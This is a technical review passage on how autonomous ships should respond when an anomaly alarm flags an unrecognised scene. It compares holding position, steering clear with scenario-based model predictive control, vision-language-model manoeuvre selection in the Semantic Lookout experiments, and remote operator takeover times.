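A perception failure can also affect a ship's ability to hold position. On this ship, one "situation awareness" system handles data from the cameras, radar, satellite receiver and compass. Glare on a lens would leave the position data intact, but a crash of the shared software could leave the ship unable to detect its surroundings or hold position. If station-keeping is meant to be a fallback for failed perception, it should have a direct feed from the satellite receiver and compass.

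### A sound ship in a strange place

The main objection to a fixed default is that designers developed these states for a different problem. Øie and colleagues give the loss of a propulsion system and worsening weather as typical reasons to enter an MRC. In cases like those, the problem is roughly known, and the system has to determine what the ship can still do. In an unknown scene, the ship may be working perfectly and staying where it is may still be a poor choice, as when a ferry stops downwind of a burning boat and leaves its passengers in the smoke.

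Supporters of a fixed default can reply that nothing limits a ship to one such state. Which MRC to enter can depend on conditions at the time, and designers can prepare several. For the harbour ferry, three would cover a lot of ground:

1. Stop and hold position.
2. Stop the thrusters and drift, if there may be people in the water close by.
3. Go back along the track the ferry has just followed.

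The third option, for the ferry to back out the way it came, is less obvious but has several advantages. Its thrusters let it reverse without turning around. The water behind it was clear a minute ago, and radar can check that it still is. Moving away from the strange scene along a known path is fairly safe, and that conclusion doesn't depend on interpreting the scene.

This reply answers much of the objection, but it requires a change to the usual way of ranking MRCs. In SAFEMASS, the ship moves to the next state when it cannot enter or maintain the first. Beside the burning boat, the ferry holds its position to within a metre and every reading is normal, so it never switches and stays in the smoke. Designers therefore need a second reason to switch, based on what is happening outside the ship. The ship can measure some useful signs without understanding the scene, such as an object drifting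 closer or a large heat source on an infrared camera. An operator can supply the rest. Øie recommends that operators be able to order a ship into an MRC whenever they distrust what the automation is doing. For this purpose, they should also be able to choose which MRC.

A diver flag gives off no heat and may not move, so no simple measurement will show that the ferry should stop its thrusters. The best protection is to stop well short of the flag. A basic anomaly monitor does not measure distance, so the ferry has to begin slowing as soon as the alarm sounds.

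The cargo ship has fewer options. It cannot reverse along a traffic lane with other ships following, and until it has left the lane, its only conservative choice is to slow down while still moving towards whatever set off the alarm.

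## The case for keeping way on and steering clear

The cargo ship can also steer around whatever set off the alarm. To steer, it needs to have way on, meaning that it is moving through the water. If it stops in the traffic lane, it can't turn when it may well need to.

A moving ship is also easier for others to predict. Officers and software on nearby vessels predict its path from its course and speed, and one early, obvious turn disrupts those predictions less than a gradual stop does when a line of ships is following. COLREG treats a change of course as often the most effective action where there is room.

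A ship under way can also move away from a hazard. If the ferry steered across the wind instead of holding position in a burning boat's smoke, its passengers could be in clean air within a minute or two. Christensen and colleagues observe that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can add to the danger.

On this view, the ship should treat anything it does not recognise as an obstacle, without waiting for it to be identified. It should pass at a wide margin and continue its voyage while the operator looks into it.

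### Marking water the ship may not enter

To steer clear, the ship must know roughly where the object is, and the alarm alone does not give its position. Radar or lidar may show an echo at a definite bearing and distance, or the camera's water map may show a patch that is not water. If the ship has only a bearing, it can mark off a whole wedge of sea along it. If glare fills the entire picture, the ship has no particular area to steer around and cannot use this response.

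The ship can record the area on an occupancy grid, a map divided into small cells that software marks as free or occupied. In *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles*, Eriksen and Breivik (2019) gave their planner a term that penalises paths through occupied cells, and tested it at full scale in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway. The static obstacles existed only in software. The test is still useful for unknown scenes because it shows that the planner will avoid whatever the grid marks, whether or not anyone has identified it. The trials do not show that a ship can mark obstacles in the right place.

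A capsized hull or a diver flag will not usually transmit AIS, so the ship has to locate them with its own sensors. Eriksen and Breivik prefer onboard sensors in general, since other vessels may lack AIS or transmit wrong information. But the data from these sensors can be noisy. An earlier algorithm performed poorly with noisy radar tracks in full-scale experiments, so they and their colleagues developed the newer planner.

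Sensors also lose track of objects. In one trial reported in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019), the radar stopped detecting another vessel after about 270 seconds, and the estimate of that vessel's course became badly wrong. A marked area can stay on the map until an operator removes it, even after the object has left the camera's view.

The margin around the object has to cover several things at once:

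margin = position error + (possible drift speed × time until passing) + allowance for what may surround the object

Suppose the position could be wrong by 50 m, the object might drift at 0.5 m per second for the five minutes until the ship passes, and the designers allow 300 m for anything unseen nearby. The margin is then 50 + 150 + 300 = 500 m. Engineers can measure or bound the first two terms, but the 300 m, more than half of the total, is a guess about what else might be near the object.

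### Scenario-based model predictive control

Once the ship has marked the area, it needs a planner to find a way past. The collision-avoidance method that simulates and scores a limited set of options can do this. It is a form of model predictive control, a general technique for choosing commands by simulating the near future. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016), in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, knew of no earlier use of it for ship collision avoidance under COLREG. Their version compares a short, fixed list of manoeuvres, and has become known as scenario-based model predictive control. It works like this:

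1. The software collects the ship's position and motion, the position and velocity of each obstacle, the charted hazards, and estimates of wind and current.
2. It combines 13 course changes, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, with four propulsion commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. That makes 52 candidates.
3. It simulates the ship's path under each candidate, including the lag in its steering and engine. The simplest prediction for an obstacle is a straight line at constant speed.
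4. It scores each path and sends the candidate with the lowest score to the autopilot.
5. It repeats the whole calculation at regular intervals, for example every five seconds.

If the software also considered one change of manoeuvre partway through, the number of combinations would rise to 52², or 2,704. The short list keeps the calculation manageable and guarantees that the software finds the best option on it.

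In slightly simplified notation, the score *H* for a candidate is

*H* = max [ *K v*² *R* + *κμ* ] + *E* + *G*

where *R* = (1 / *t*^*p*) × (*s* / *d*)^*q* if *d* ≤ *s*, and *R* = 0 otherwise.

Here *d* is the predicted distance to an obstacle at time *t* from now, and *s* is the safety margin. Typical values are *p* = 1 and *q* = 4, so halving the distance to an obstacle already inside the margin multiplies the risk by 16. The relative speed *v* is squared, as it is in impact energy, and the weight *K* can depend on the kind of object. *μ* is 1 if the path breaks the rules for head-on or crossing encounters and 0 otherwise, and *κ* sets the size of that penalty. *E* is the effort, which covers loss of speed, change of course and any departure from the previous command. *G* is a penalty for going near shallow water.

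The effort term supports the claim that a moving ship can be predictable. It favours a steady course and speed, penalises turns to port more than turns to starboard, and stops the software from changing an earlier decision unless the gain is considerable.

The maximum is taken over all obstacles and all moments, so only the worst moment counts. Passing close to five strange objects therefore adds no more penalty than passing close to the most dangerous of them. The software also penalises collisions rather than prohibiting them, so it can always choose an option, even when every option looks bad. A marked area handled this way carries a very high penalty for entry but is never completely closed.

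### Three candidates compared

Suppose the cargo ship is making 12 knots and an unknown, stationary object lies 1,800 m ahead, 100 m to port of its track. The margin is 500 m. For simplicity, the ship changes speed or course instantly and then runs straight. Time *t* is in minutes, and *K* is set so that *K v*² equals 1 at 12 knots. Halving the speed adds 2 points of effort, a 15° turn to starboard adds 2.25, and any change of command adds 1 more.

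| Candidate | Closest approach | Time until then | Collision term | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 100 m | 4.9 min | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| Slow to 6 knots | 100 m | 9.7 min | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Turn 15° to starboard | 560 m | 4.6 min | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

In the first row, the collision term is (500/100)⁴ / 4.9, or about 129. Halving the speed doubles the time, which halves the term, and the lower speed then quarters it. Turning takes the ship outside the margin, so it is clearly the better choice. It also takes the ship about 440 m off its route, which is acceptable only if the master has approved a route margin at least that wide.

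The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 80 m, which might be enough for a charted buoy, the first candidate never comes inside it and scores zero, so the ship would sail straight on. In this scheme, calling an object "unknown" changes the ship's behaviour only through *s* and *K*, and designers have to choose both without knowing what the object is.

A turn does not always score best under this method, either. Suppose a fishing boat is crossing from starboard, and turning would bring the ship close enough to incur a rule penalty of 20, while slowing would let the boat pass well ahead. The turn now scores 23.25, and slowing has the lower score, 19.

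### What the trials support

Johansen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, but one case fairly directly supports keeping way on. The simulated ship was overtaking a slower vessel while two others approached from each side, and the basic algorithm would have ordered a long stop. When the researchers included the drift from a 5 m/s side wind, stopping no longer counted as safe, and the ship made two turns to starboard.

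In another case, the ship became more cautious when the planner allowed for errors of 1 m per second in the obstacles' speed and 3° in their bearing, and it stopped to let the traffic pass. An unknown object brings a lot of uncertainty, so a planner built to steer clear may still stop. *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario based mpc* (Tengesdal, 2020) presents a version of the planner that estimates the probability of collision by sampling possible positions and speeds for each obstacle. It handles uncertain movement better than a few fixed variations can, but it cannot represent uncertainty about what an obstacle is.

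Kufoalor and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance*, have since tested a collision avoidance system of this type in the North Sea, in a challenge set by the Dutch research institute Deltares and involving the coastguard and navy. The system found safe solutions in difficult situations, and in most cases behaved much as an experienced mariner would expect. But it took its data on other vessels from AIS, so the trials are little evidence of how it would handle an object that transmits nothing.

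The autonomous craft was less consistently predictable in the branching-course trials, which relied on radar. In two runs, another vessel approached from starboard and the craft had to give way. In one run it passed behind the other vessel, as COLREG prefers, but in the other run it turned to port and crossed ahead. It avoided a collision both times, though an officer on the other vessel might not have expected it to cross ahead.

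*Safe Motion Planning and Control Using Predictive and Adaptive Barrier Methods* (2025) offers newer evidence for small craft in tight spaces. Its planner represents obstacles as ellipses, regardless of what they are. All ten physical runs succeeded, but the planner assumes static obstacles, and in some cases a way through opened only because the obstacles happened to drift apart.

The harbour ferry might do better to combine steering and slowing. *Solgenia* (2025), a paper about a test vessel for autonomous water taxis, sets one distance at which the vessel should slow down and another at which there is a major risk of collision. The software can slow the vessel along its path by any amount, or hold it at a fixed point. The hard case is an obstacle that appears suddenly at close range, when there would also be the least time after an anomaly alarm to mark anything on a map.

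### Routes that keep a way out

A ship that steers around an object it does not recognise may end up somewhere it can neither stop nor turn back. For example, if the only way past lies between the object and a shoal, a second alarm could go off when the ship is halfway through. The ship should therefore check that it will have a way out before it enters the gap.

Researchers have studied this problem in ships mainly through loss of power. Simon Blindheim's thesis, *Risk-aware decision-making and control of autonomous ships*, includes work with Gros and Johansen on emergency planning for a ship that has lost some of its ability to manoeuvre, for instance through a thruster fault. In *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization*, Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen (2023) then planned the route of a fully working ship so that a later blackout would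 do little harm.

Their software takes points along a proposed route and simulates what would happen if propulsion and steering failed at each one. Wind and current carry the simulated ship until it runs aground or the simulation ends. The time this takes determines how long the machinery has to restart:

P(grounding) = P(loss of power) × P(no restart before the ship drifts aground)

Suppose a ship has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing power on a stretch of route and would then drift towards the rocks at 0.5 m per second. If it passes 600 m from them, it has 20 minutes to restart. With a 95% chance of restarting in that time, the probability of grounding is 0.0005 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000. If it passes at 150 m, it has only five minutes. With a 60% chance of restarting in that time, the probability is 1 in 5,000, eight times higher. A rock upwind at the same distance would add almost no risk because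 the ship would drift away from it, yet a fixed safety margin would be the same for both.

The planner weighs this risk against fuel and detours, and can move the route away from danger or switch to a more robust engine arrangement that burns more fuel. In a simulation with an 81.5 m cargo ship among islands near Ålesund in Norway, an island lay across the planned route, and the planner chose the slower way around it because the total expected cost was lower. Blindheim and colleagues chose the cost weights partly to produce interesting behaviour and judged the routes by eye, so the simulation is a proof of concept.

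The same planner generates a route on each side of any unexpected obstacle, such as a fish farm missing from the chart, so it could do this for a marked unknown area too. But the paper describing the planner warns that too large a fixed buffer around obstacles can close a narrow strait. That is a serious problem for the wide-margin approach, because the less the ship knows about an object, the wider the margin it has to leave.

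Steering clear also needs a fallback. In *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023), Blindheim, Johansen and Utne derive a planner's penalties and limits from a systematic study of what could go wrong. They assume that the ship can take emergency measures or hand over to an operator if the risk passes a threshold.

These studies examine where a disabled ship would drift. After an unknown-scene alarm, it often matters more where a working ship could wait. The same kind of scoring could cover this by estimating how long the ship would need from each point to reach an anchorage or enough open water to circle slowly. NTNU's *Enhancing Autonomous Ship Safety Through Fallback State-Driven Mission Replanning*, a student project proposal with the ship-technology company Kongsberg Maritime, describes a similar approach, in which a ship would compare alternative plans when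 its fallback states might not be available. The proposal has no results.

Work on road vehicles and robots has gone further. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) lets a car take its next step only if the car will still have a safe fallback afterwards, however hidden road users move within the planner's assumptions. If the planner finds no such step, the car follows its previous fallback. The method in *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) computes a main plan together with a contingency plan that must end in a state where the vehicle can safely remain.

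The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that for a car, that state is usually a standstill. A ship that cannot hold position needs somewhere to go. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) suits such a ship better because it requires every point on the planned path to have a feasible manoeuvre to a chosen recovery target. For the cargo ship, the target could be an anchorage outside the lane. Before entering the gap beside the shoal, the ship would check that it could still reach the anchorage from every point along the way, and stay out if it could not.

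### Where a wide margin is not enough

None of these planners overcomes the objection from Christensen and colleagues that geometry alone doesn't show what the objects in a scene mean. Divers may be some way from their flag. A tug and a barge may look like two separate vessels with a passable gap between them, even though a tow line connects them.

A wide margin partly addresses this. If the divers stay within 300 m of their flag, the 500 m margin in the example keeps the cargo ship away from them, even though the software has not detected them. The ferry cannot keep that margin in a harbour channel 150 m wide. A flag in the middle leaves at most 75 m on either side, so the ferry has to stop or go back.

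Margins can also cover a tow line, if they are wide enough to meet. Suppose the tug and barge are 400 m apart. Margins of 100 m around each leave a gap of 200 m, and the planner may well send the ship through it and over the line. Margins of 200 m or more close the gap. But tugs and barges are both familiar, so the monitor may not flag them, and the planner may then give each its ordinary margin instead of the wider one for unknown objects. The ship would need some other sign of the tow, such as the tug's lights or its AIS data.

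In other scenes, which side the ship passes on matters more than how far away it stays. Smoke and burning fuel spread downwind and down-current, so a circle around a burning boat is too large on one side and may be too small on the other. A dredger at work may hoist two balls on the side where its equipment obstructs the water and two diamonds on the side where ships may pass. A planner that treats either vessel as a plain obstacle will choose the side that gives the more efficient route, which may be the dangerous one.

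If the unrecognised object is a person in the water, however, the ship should help rescue them as well as avoid hitting them. The planner would steer past at 500 m, score the manoeuvre as a success and return to its route, leaving the person in the water. Someone would have to realise that the ship had passed a person and turn the ship back.

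## The case for choosing the manoeuvre from what the scene means

The weakness of always stopping or always steering clear is that the ship responds the same way to a swimmer, a fire and an inflatable toy. Christensen and colleagues argue that the right action can depend on what the scene means, and that software can now work out enough of that meaning to choose better than a fixed rule. They propose that a vision-language model pick the fallback manoeuvre while the operator prepares to take over.

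A vision-language model is a neural network that can describe a picture and answer questions about it. It is trained on very large collections of images and text, which cover far more than ships and may include photographs and diving manuals that show diver flags. The model therefore has some chance of recognising a diver flag even though no engineer put it on a list of objects to detect.

The model only chooses from a short list of manoeuvres that ordinary software has already checked for open water, so an absurd output can't send the ship into a quay. The model can still make a bad choice, because the software doesn't consider what the scene means.

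### A fast alarm and a slow answer

Large models take seconds to reply, so a ship can't wait for one to assess every camera frame. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for drones and other robots that runs an embedding-based monitor continuously and queries a large model only after the monitor raises an alarm. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, took 19 seconds on average to reply.

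A drone can fly far in that time, so they also built a planner that keeps the fallbacks within reach. Besides the normal route, it computes a recovery plan for each fallback, such as a different landing site. All the recovery plans share the same opening stretch, which lasts as long as the large model could need to answer. After an alarm the drone flies that stretch, which in practice means slowing down, and it can still reach whichever fallback the model then picks.

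In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. It did so in 23% of scenarios with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that started planning only after detecting the danger. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the reply, far less than the 19 seconds GPT-4 took in the timing test. The guarantee also does not cover whether the model picks the right fallback. In a separate text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

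Christensen and colleagues took over the alarm and the two speeds, but they describe no planner of this kind. Their version of the alarm works as follows. GPT-4o describes the camera image in one sentence, sticking to things that matter for navigation. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, and the software compares it with embeddings from 1,000 ordinary maritime images:

score = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any stored scene)

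Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The monitor raises the alarm when the score exceeds 0.2375, a limit the researchers set so that 95% of the stored scenes score at or below it when each is compared with all the others.

They tested the alarm on 100 other ordinary images and ten into which they had edited something strange. It caught all ten, with false alarms on about 4% of the ordinary ones. With only ten strange images, a true detection rate as low as 72% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% level. The strange scenes they mention (a burning dock, sheets of ice and floating containers) are also conspicuous. A diver flag is small, and the alarm can react to it only if GPT-4o's sentence reflects it in some way. GPT-4o did badly on diver flags in the main experiments, so the alarm may well fail to go off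 in the scenes that most need interpreting.

The maritime alarm is also slower than the original. Sinha and colleagues ran the original at about 20 checks a second on a small onboard computer. Christensen and colleagues used a cloud service to generate the sentences and managed one check every one or two seconds.

### How Semantic Lookout picks a path

The part that chooses the manoeuvre is called Semantic Lookout. It goes through these steps once per alarm:

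1. A program marks every pixel in a single frame from the forward camera as water or not water.
2. For each water pixel, the software calculates the clearance, which is the distance in pixels to the nearest thing that is not water.
3. It generates many short, straight paths fanning out from the bow and draws them onto the image. It discards any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of something else.
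4. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths, spread as widely as possible across the picture, and numbers them. Option 0 is to hold position.
5. The vision-language model receives the numbered picture and replies in a fixed format. It gives what it sees, why that matters and what the vessel should do, each in at most 15 words, and then the number of its choice and its confidence.
6. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot, or holds position, until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

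The 40-pixel margin is a crude measure of distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels (an illustrative figure), it gives 4 m of sideways room at a range of 100 m but only 0.4 m at 10 m, so the margin is smallest close to the vessel, where it matters most. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and would use radar, lidar or stereo cameras in a production system.

The vessel holds position and notifies the control centre if the model times out or replies in the wrong format, or if no path survives the checks. The prompt also includes an instruction to prefer option 0 when uncertain. These defaults handle a missing answer well but do not catch a wrong one. If the model mistakes the diver flag for a buoy and picks the path beside it, the reply is still in the correct format, so the vessel sets off along that path.

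The operator can take over at any time by using the joystick, which changes the blending factor α. While the operator pushes the joystick past a threshold, α rises at a rate of 1/*T*, so the operator gains full control in *T* seconds. Once the operator has let go for *T* seconds, α falls at the same rate.

Suppose *T* is five seconds under the second rule, and an operator stops the vessel, lets go of the controls and searches the camera picture for divers. The software starts to regain control after five seconds and has full control after ten. After an unexplained alarm, it would be safer if the software did not regain any control until the operator deliberately handed it back.

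### What the models recognised

The test used 40 camera images from milliAmpere, a 5 m research vessel, in a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a real diver flag and ten a real person in the water. For the other twenty, the researchers used an AI image editor to add a fire or a sign, such as a keep-out notice, to an ordinary picture. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several at more than one level of reasoning effort, for a total of 21 settings.

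The first experiment asked whether the models understood the scenes. GPT-5 acted as judge, comparing each reply with a short description that a person had written. It marked three things from 0 to 1, and the researchers combined the marks:

awareness = 0.5 × hazard + 0.25 × implication + 0.25 × action

Suppose a model responds to a diver flag with "marker ahead, keep clear". It might get 0.5 for detecting a marker of some kind, 0 for the implication because the response does not mention divers, and 0.5 for a safe but vague action. Its awareness score would be 0.375.

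GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 with an average reply time of 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 scored 0.87 at both medium effort, which took 30 seconds, and high effort, which took 59. The margins of error are about ±0.06, so these scores are hard to tell apart and give little reason to wait for the slower model.

Scores varied widely between scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at high effort both scored above 0.9 on fires and signs and about 0.9 on people in the water, but 0.53 and 0.62 respectively on diver flags. Across all the models, the worst quarter of replies included 64% of those about diver flags, 30% of those about people in the water and 1% of those about fires.

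Some of these poor replies still gave sensible advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, even though the model had not recognised the hazard. An operator reading "slow down, keep clear" could not tell that the model had mistaken the flag for a buoy. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the models saw few diver flags in training and that mounting the flag on a blue buoy made it harder to recognise.

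Using a language model as the judge is also questionable, especially when models from its own family score highest. GPT-5 was not told which company's model had written each reply, but it could still have favoured a style like its own. People did the judging in the second experiment, and OpenAI's models led there too, so bias in the judge is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Which paths they chose

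In the second experiment, at least 11 people rated each scene, marking every option they considered acceptable and the one they thought best. Christensen and colleagues do not say whether any of the raters were mariners. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters had marked it so. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority choice, or holding position if there was none.

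GPT-5 at low effort did best. It chose an acceptable option in 0.68 of the scenes, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.80. Always holding position was acceptable in 0.45 [0.31, 0.60], and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 0.50 [0.35, 0.65]. In numbers of scenes:

| Scene type | GPT-5, low effort | Hold position | Furthest to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (edited), of 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
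| Sign (edited), of 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Diver flag (real), of 10 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water (real), of 10 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| All 40 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

All three methods faced the same scenes, so the overlap between their intervals does not settle much. The comparison depends on how often one method succeeded where another failed. The published totals are consistent with the model succeeding in nine scenes where holding position failed, and with no scenes the other way round, which would be strong evidence for the model. They are also consistent with 18 scenes in the model's favour and nine against, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

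There are other reasons to expect less than 0.68 in use. GPT-5 at low effort scored highest of 21 settings on these same scenes, and luck usually raises the top score in such a comparison a little. At high effort, the same model made an acceptable choice in only 22 scenes. The 0.68 is also based on the majority of three answers, while the running system uses only one.

The results by scene are a problem for the main argument. In the 20 real scenes, the rule of going furthest to starboard gave an acceptable result 14 times and the model 11 times. The model's overall lead over that rule comes entirely from the edited pictures, mostly the signs. But the starboard path was among the raters' preferred options in only five of the 40 scenes, compared with 19 for the model's choices and 15 for holding position.

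The table is also evidence against always stopping, since raters accepted holding position in only one of the ten diver-flag scenes. No single default worked everywhere. Going to starboard was fine beside a diver flag but nearly always wrong beside a sign. In response to the simple rules' good results, Christensen and colleagues argue that a default may be acceptable most of the time, but the risk lies in the few scenes where it isn't.

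Recognising a scene did not reliably lead to a good choice. GPT-4.1, the fast model with an awareness of 0.83, chose acceptably in 18 scenes. Always holding position gives the same total, and the same count in every scene type. GPT-4.1 most likely chose to hold position nearly every time, as the prompt advises when in doubt. A ship that always held position would get the same result without waiting for a model.

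The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Switching to a neutral prompt raised GPT-5's score at minimal effort from 0.60 to 0.68 on acceptable choices but lowered it from 0.40 to 0.36 on best choices. A designer who rephrases the instructions would have to test the whole system again.

### Moving away from a fire

Acceptability is a matter of opinion, so the third experiment measured the vessel's distance from a fire. The researchers marked the fire's position in each of the ten fire scenes and simulated the vessel moving along its chosen path at 1 knot. After 60 seconds, the paths GPT-5 chose at low effort had increased the distance by 3.5 m on average. Holding position left it unchanged, the starboard path reduced it by 2.9 m and keeping course reduced it by 4.3 m.

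The vessel ended up further away on average, but the gain was small and uneven. The best scene accounted for 19.5 m, more than half of the total for all ten, while the other nine averaged about 1.7 m. During the first ten seconds the vessel moved 0.3 m closer on average, because every path leads forward from the bow. The list of paths did not include backing away, which the harbour ferry could do easily.

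An edited picture also cannot show how a fire develops. The simulated fire stayed in one place, and there was no wind to blow smoke across the vessel's path. A gain of 3.5 m would matter little if the vessel ended up downwind of the fire.

### Five runs on the water

The last experiment ran the whole chain on the real vessel, in the same five diver-flag sessions that tested the handover screens. The team triggered the alarm by hand, so the runs did not test whether the monitor would notice the flag. GPT-5 at medium effort took about 30 seconds to choose the path. In the run the researchers describe in detail, it recognised the flag to starboard and kept to the middle of the channel, left of the buoy. All five operators then took control and brought the vessel safely to a dock.

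The five participants came from within the project. Three had no boating experience, and none had driven a vessel remotely. They were to imagine being captains in charge of ten ferries, but they had only one vessel to handle. According to the protocol, staff brought each participant to the controls after the model had selected a manoeuvre and the vessel had begun to move, so nobody had to wait the 30 seconds.

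The operators wanted a clear display of who was in control because several of them did not know whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. Some coped with the pressure by ignoring the model's written explanation and relying on what they could see. That weakens one of the advantages claimed for a vision-language model, that its explanations show the operator why the ship is moving as it is. All five operators said the system was more useful than no guidance, but none of them tried the task without it.

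The parts work together on real hardware, but it would take a larger trial, with experienced operators and a comparison group, to show whether they make a handover safer.

### From a test boat to a working ship

In every experiment the vessel started from rest and then moved at 1 knot. A working ship is already moving when the alarm sounds, and it keeps moving while the model prepares its answer. If the two example ships held their speed, they would cover these distances:

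| Model and effort | Average reply | Ferry at 5 knots | Cargo ship at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 15 m | 35 m |
| GPT-5, low | 17 s | 44 m | 106 m |
| GPT-5, medium | 30 s | 77 m | 185 m |

This is a serious problem for the ferry. With a kayak-sized object 60 m ahead, the best-performing model would not return an answer until the ferry was 16 m away. Semantic Lookout also fixes its paths to positions on the water at the moment of the alarm, so by then the ferry could have passed the end of several of them. The ferry needs to slow down or stop before querying the model. Slowing down therefore complements this approach, as it did for the drones.

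If the object is 1.5 nautical miles away, it hardly matters that the cargo ship travels 106 m during the delay. But paths that suit a 5 m boat at 1 knot are no use to a ship 150 m long, and every default in Semantic Lookout ends in holding position, which the cargo ship cannot do. The ship's designers would need a different list of options, perhaps with a turn to starboard within the route margin, a slow steady course and an exit from the lane. They would also need a new fallback for when the model fails to reply.

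The system decides only once, so if the person in the water drifts into the vessel's path or the fire spreads, the vessel carries on until the operator steps in. Christensen and colleagues recommend that a working system repeatedly query a model that answers in under ten seconds, and use a slower one when there is time. This would help with moving hazards, but the best of the fast settings, GPT-5 at minimal effort, chose acceptably in 24 scenes, which reduces the lead over the starboard rule to four scenes. A model that gives a different answer every few seconds could also make the ship weave, unless the software penalises changes of decision, as the collision-avoidance planners do.

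All the models ran on remote servers. If a storm or a dead zone cuts the connection, the ship loses both the operator and the model, just when it most needs a substitute for the operator. Christensen and colleagues suggest smaller models that can run on the ship, trained further on maritime scenes, though they have not tested any. To address the limited view, they propose combining data from several sensors into an overhead map and replanning as the scene changes. They present their results as evidence that the approach is promising, but do not claim to have shown that it is safe enough to deploy.

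### Later results

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well recognise more diver flags. But better recognition alone would not give the vessel more paths to choose from or a wider view.

A later maritime test points to the same gap between describing and deciding. Guan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterVideoQA*, collected 3,029 short videos from rivers, lakes, canals, moats, harbours and the sea, and wrote questions about them, some on what is visible and others on what a vessel should do. They also built a system called NaviMind, which can look up the navigation rules before it answers and then checks its own reasoning. Its largest version scored 0.55 on questions about what is visible and 0.43 on questions about action. Action was the weakest category for all the systems in that comparison. (The scoring differs from that of Christensen and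 colleagues, so only the order of the categories is comparable.)

NaviMind uses fairly small models, of the size Christensen and colleagues envisage for onboard use, yet its answers took between 10 and 20 seconds. Guan and colleagues report that fog and glare at night can badly degrade its performance, and that it can't locate safe water precisely in the image. Encounters between several vessels also remain difficult. *WaterVideoQA* tests answers to questions, not manoeuvres, so it shows only that the weakness persists in a larger set of scenes. The harbour experiments did not measure whether the chosen paths obeyed COLREG among moving traffic. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists interpreting those rules and translating them into algorithms among the continuing challenges for collision avoidance.

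If models are better at identifying what is in a scene than at picking one path out of 16, designers could use them only for that. The ferry might have just the three responses proposed earlier: holding position, drifting or going back the way it came. The model would report whether there could be people in the water or a fire nearby, and fixed rules would turn that report into one of the three. An authority could check those rules in advance, and a vague report would lead to a known default. Sinha and colleagues gave their drones a similarly short list of responses. This design would still fail if the model missed a diver flag, so the ferry would have to slow down and call the operator whatever the model reported.

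## Whether a remote operator can take over in time

After calling for help, a ship has to cope on its own until the operator takes over. Published takeover times range from under 20 seconds to 10 minutes, partly because some researchers measured the time until a person switched to manual control, while others measured the time until the person felt ready to make decisions.

### The parts of takeover time

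A takeover has five steps, and the data link adds a delay:

1. **Noticing:** the operator becomes aware of the alarm.
2. **Reaching the controls:** the operator turns to the right screen, or walks to the right room.
3. **Understanding:** the operator works out what the ship is doing, where the traffic is and what the strange thing might be.
4. **Deciding:** the operator chooses what to do.
5. **Acting:** the operator switches to manual control and gives the first command.

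Suppose the ferry meets a diver flag and the operator is already at the console. In this example, with invented figures, the operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alarm, 2 to find the right screen, 30 to work out that there may be divers, 5 to decide to stop the thrusters and 2 to do it. The link adds 1 second, for a total of 43. Working out that there may be divers takes about 70% of that time, so halving all the other times would save less than 7 seconds.

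The link delays both the alarm sent to shore and the command sent back. If the operator needs half a minute to take over, a total delay of one second hardly matters, although it makes close steering harder. A weak link does more harm if it forces the ship to send a coarser picture, because the operator may be unable to make out a small flag and so take longer to understand the scene.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. An operator can switch to manual within two seconds and only then start working out what is going on. The switch is much easier to time because a simulator records it automatically, whereas researchers have to ask people what they understood.

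### Twenty seconds or sixty

In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised a simulated milliAmpere2, an 8.4 m passenger ferry designed to cross a 100 m canal in Trondheim. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played computer games.

The ferry crossed at 3 knots under software control. When a small boat came within 40 m, the ferry gradually stopped to let it pass, as the real ferry does. Stopping put the ferry on a collision course with a second boat, which was approaching at about 5 knots. The software could deal with only one boat, so the second would hit the ferry unless the participant stepped in.

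The researchers gave participants either 20 or 60 seconds between the start of the hazard and the collision. They also varied whether the software sent a request to take over, and whether the participant had one ferry in light traffic or three in heavier traffic. A takeover counted as timely if the participant switched to manual before the collision:

| Situation | Timely with 20 s | Timely with 60 s |
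|---|---|---|
| One ferry, request sent | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, no request | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, request sent | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, no request | 0% | 100% |

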